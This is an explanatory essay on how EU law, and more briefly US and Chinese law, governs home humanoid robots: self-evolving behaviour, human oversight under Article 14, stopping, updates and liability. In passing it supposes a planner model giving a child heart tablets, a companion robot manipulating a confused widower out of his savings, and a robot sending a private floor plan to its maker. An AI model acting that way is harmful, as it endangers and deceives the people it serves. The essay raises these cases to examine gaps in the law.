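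Even if the humanoid counts as machinery, it is high-risk only if it needs an independent assessment. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the regulation requires this assessment for six categories. Most are unrelated to robots, but one covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and another covers machines with such systems built in.

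The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The testing company Intertek (2025) calls this a grey area and says the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. Read narrowly, the term means that a system keeps learning after it is sold, but a broad reading includes any behaviour learned from data, even if the learning stopped at the factory. Under the broad reading, the humanoid's status could depend on whether it learned from data how to detect people and when to brake.

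| What controls the braking | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A distance sensor and a fixed rule | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| A trained network that doesn't learn in the home | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| A trained network that keeps learning in the home | High-risk | High-risk |

Monthly updates blur the table further, because a network that never changes itself may still be quite different a year after the sale.

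The rules also leave a gap in the case of the robot with the distance sensor. Suppose its planner, a vision-language model, decides to give a child heart tablets. Under the Omnibus, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, even if the maker presents it as a convenience. The planner therefore meets the first condition, but it may not meet the others. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure, such as braking for a person, and choosing what to fetch does not obviously qualify. The planner could therefore avoid an independent assessment, even though the distance sensor cannot stop the robot from giving the child the tablets.

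A robot can also be high-risk because of what its AI does. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, which means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images. A companion robot that reads its owner's face to judge whether she is lonely could be high-risk from December 2027, while one that carries kettles past children but doesn't read emotions might not be. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption.

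### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
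- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The wording about a safe state suits a humanoid well because it lets the robot sit down before its power goes off. The point about relying too much on the system is less useful, because guests in the Hertfordshire experiment mostly obeyed even a robot they distrusted.

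Article 14 also seems to have been written with workplaces in mind. The maker must supply the system to a "deployer" in a way that makes oversight possible, but a person who uses AI privately isn't a deployer and has none of a deployer's duties. It makes sense not to penalise people for supervising their home robots badly, but the Act also defines instructions for use as information for the deployer, and a private home may not have a deployer. The general duty to make oversight effective would still apply, and a regulator could reasonably read it as covering households.

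If a care agency sends the robot to a client, the agency is the deployer and must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The client could therefore have better protection than someone who bought the same model themselves.

### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

If the humanoid is high-risk because it is machinery, Article 14 won't apply to it directly. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's product list to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, data, record-keeping and serious-incident reporting. It must do so through delegated acts, detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

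The new requirements must provide a consistent level of protection, but they don't have to copy Article 14. EUROGIP points out that their effect will depend on the Commission's exact wording. This flexibility could be an advantage for home robots, because the Commission could write the oversight rules for the people who live with the machine instead of for a deployer.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, from August 2026, argues that the change creates a more immediate danger by leaving machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties for two years. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record that would explain why. The gap is real, but removing machinery from the AI Act's direct rules caused less of it than the article suggests. Machinery would have had to wait anyway, because the same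 duties for AI in other products don't start until 2 August 2028.

A greater risk is that the delegated acts will be late or weak. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the proposal for this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* notes that machinery was the only one of twelve sectors to leave the Act's framework.

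Some robots could avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties by going on sale before the duties start. Once a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A companion robot with emotion recognition that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, which would give its maker a reason to describe every software update as minor.

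### Learning, supervision and stopping

The Machinery Regulation already contains some rules for robots that learn, in an annex of safety requirements. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some degree of autonomy, the main ones are roughly these:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must allow people to correct it at all times, so that it stays safe.
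- Software that ensures a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year so that authorities can check compliance.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why.

The duty to explain planned actions could help people at home a lot. The limit to a "defined task" suits a robot lawn mower better than a humanoid marketed for its ability to learn new chores. If the maker defines the task as "housework", the rule excludes very little. The records would be useful after an accident, but the rule provides them for authorities and doesn't give the mother whose letters went in the bin a way to see them.

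*The new machinery regulation is published*, by the farm machinery trade body CEMA, explains that an autonomous mobile machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. On a farm, the supervisor could be a farmer with a tablet. In a home, it might be the owner, who could be asleep, or a company employee, who would need to see into the living room. The regulation requires this function only "where relevant", and a maker might well argue that it isn't relevant to a home robot.

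An emergency stop must generally end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks. This wording allows a humanoid to crouch before it loses power, but the more detailed technical standards are harder to apply to humanoids.

The regulation also has a weakness in how it treats software updates. A software change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, among other conditions. If a manufacturer plans monthly updates from the start, those updates might never count, even if the robot behaves very differently after two years. The AI Act's definition is stricter because it depends on whether the original safety assessment covered the change. The Commission could usefully include that test in the delegated acts.

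### ISO 13482 and robots that balance

Laws mostly set aims, and standards describe ways to meet them. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but if the EU has formally recognised a standard, authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, starts with a risk assessment. The maker lists the hazards of normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, reduces the risk, and checks what is left. The maker should first try to design out a hazard, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings only for what remains. For a robot that carries hot water, this would mean a closed lid and a low speed first, then a sensor that detects people, and finally a warning about children in the manual.

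The standard requires designers to make sure that a robot's wrong autonomous decisions don't lead to an unacceptable risk. They can make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm a wrong one can do, for example with a locked tablet dispenser. The standard is older than the language models that now plan robots' actions, and it gives makers little help in deciding what error rate is acceptable for such a model. Its replacement is still awaiting approval.

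The usual rules on stopping are a problem for robots that have to balance. ISO's general standard for emergency stops accepts only methods that end with the power off. A humanoid halfway up the stairs with a tray may have no stable position it can get into, so none of these methods would be safe.

In 2025, ISO was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. It covers industrial robots, though it should also help designers of home humanoids. A family with a crawling baby can't mark off an area where nobody walks next to the robot, as an employer can.

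### When an update injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and each member country has to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers responsible for defects in updates under their control. Suppose a robot works well for a year, and then an update makes it grip a glass so hard that the glass breaks and cuts the owner's hand. Under the 1985 directive, the maker could argue that the defect didn't exist when it sold the robot. The new directive rules out this defence if the maker controlled the update. The maker can also be liable if it doesn't provide an update that the robot needs to stay safe.

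Owners may find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a neural network, so courts can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Owners may therefore get to see the robot's records in court even though the Machinery Regulation doesn't give them access.

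The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed personal data. The mother's letters count as property but have almost no market value. Whether she could get compensation for the emotional loss depends on national law. If a robot works perfectly and sends its maker a floor plan that the owner wanted to keep private, the directive gives her no claim for that alone.

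### The United States and China

The United States does not generally require government approval before a home robot goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory standards and seek recalls, and makers must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard. An injured person can sue under state law over a faulty design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. The prospect of a large award gives makers a strong reason to be careful, but the lawsuit comes after the injury. Courts have also disagreed about whether software on its own is a product, which could affect a claim if the fault lies in a later update.

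China has gone further in writing standards specifically for humanoids. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for such standards that includes safety and ethics. Shanghai industry bodies had already issued voluntary guidelines in 2024 that called for makers to protect human dignity and prepare for emergencies. A framework like this mostly organises standards that experts still have to write, so it doesn't yet limit how hard a robot may push a person. For now, an injured owner probably gets more help from China's Civil Code, which makes producers liable for defective products and requires them to warn customers or recall a product if they discover a defect after the sale.

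### The makers' case against heavier rules

Manufacturers argue that the EU is introducing rules without first making clear how to follow them. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) said in January that important cybersecurity requirements were unclear and that the relevant standards weren't due until late 2026, shortly before the regulation applies. It also warned that companies might have to go through compliance twice because a separate cybersecurity law starts later, and that small firms would suffer most.

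In their *Joint industry position*, industry groups also ask for a delay of at least 24 months before learned safety systems need an independent assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposes the delay, says the 24 months would begin only once the Commission's guide to the machinery rules covers the topic.

The complaint about clarity is justified. A company can't plan properly without knowing whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stopped learning at the factory. Assessing the same brake under two laws would also add cost without making the robot much safer. Higher costs could delay robots for people with disabilities, who may benefit most from them. The Omnibus already deals with much of this duplication by putting the technical AI requirements for machinery into one law.

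The argument for postponing independent assessments is weaker, because the delay would depend on a guide that might be late. Independent checks are also most useful when a maker's own methods are new and unproven. Similarly, under the Machinery Regulation, if a category of machine poses a serious inherent risk, the grounds for requiring an outside assessment include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess a new technology.

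The Commission could use these grounds to add home humanoids to the list of machines that always need one. This would settle the argument about self-evolving behaviour for these robots. But when the Commission considers a new category, it must look at accident data from at least the previous four years. There is hardly any for home humanoids, so if it waits for good data, people may get hurt first.

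### Conflicts of interest and control at home

Safety law deals mainly with whether a robot might injure someone, and much less with whose goals it serves. The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, comes closest to a rule on conflicts of interest. It prohibits AI that uses deceptive techniques, or exploits weaknesses due to age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a companion robot that frightened a confused widower into handing over his savings, but probably not to one that gently encouraged him to keep paying for his subscription instead of calling a friend.

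Data protection law covers some of the remaining conflicts. A maker needs a legal basis for collecting recordings from a home, and people can ask the maker what data it holds about them. But the law exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may give little protection to a mother whose son watches her through the robot's camera.

None of these safety laws determines who in a family should control the robot. A maker could meet the technical requirements and still give control of every setting to the person who created the account. If a son created the account, his mother has no clear right under these laws to decide what the robot does with her letters.

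Even if the law requires makers to make oversight possible, a household may be unable to exercise it. For example, a stop button, a clear manual and regular alerts may not help an owner who is asleep when the robot makes a mistake. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to consider the knowledge and experience they can expect from a deployer, the likely setting, and the effects on children and other vulnerable people. The Commission could build on this by requiring makers to test whether ordinary owners can stop their robots.

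The results of such tests would also matter after an accident. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can reduce an injured person's compensation if their own fault contributed to the damage. A maker could argue that the owner failed to follow the instruction to supervise the robot at all times, and the owner would need to show that hardly anyone could have followed it.
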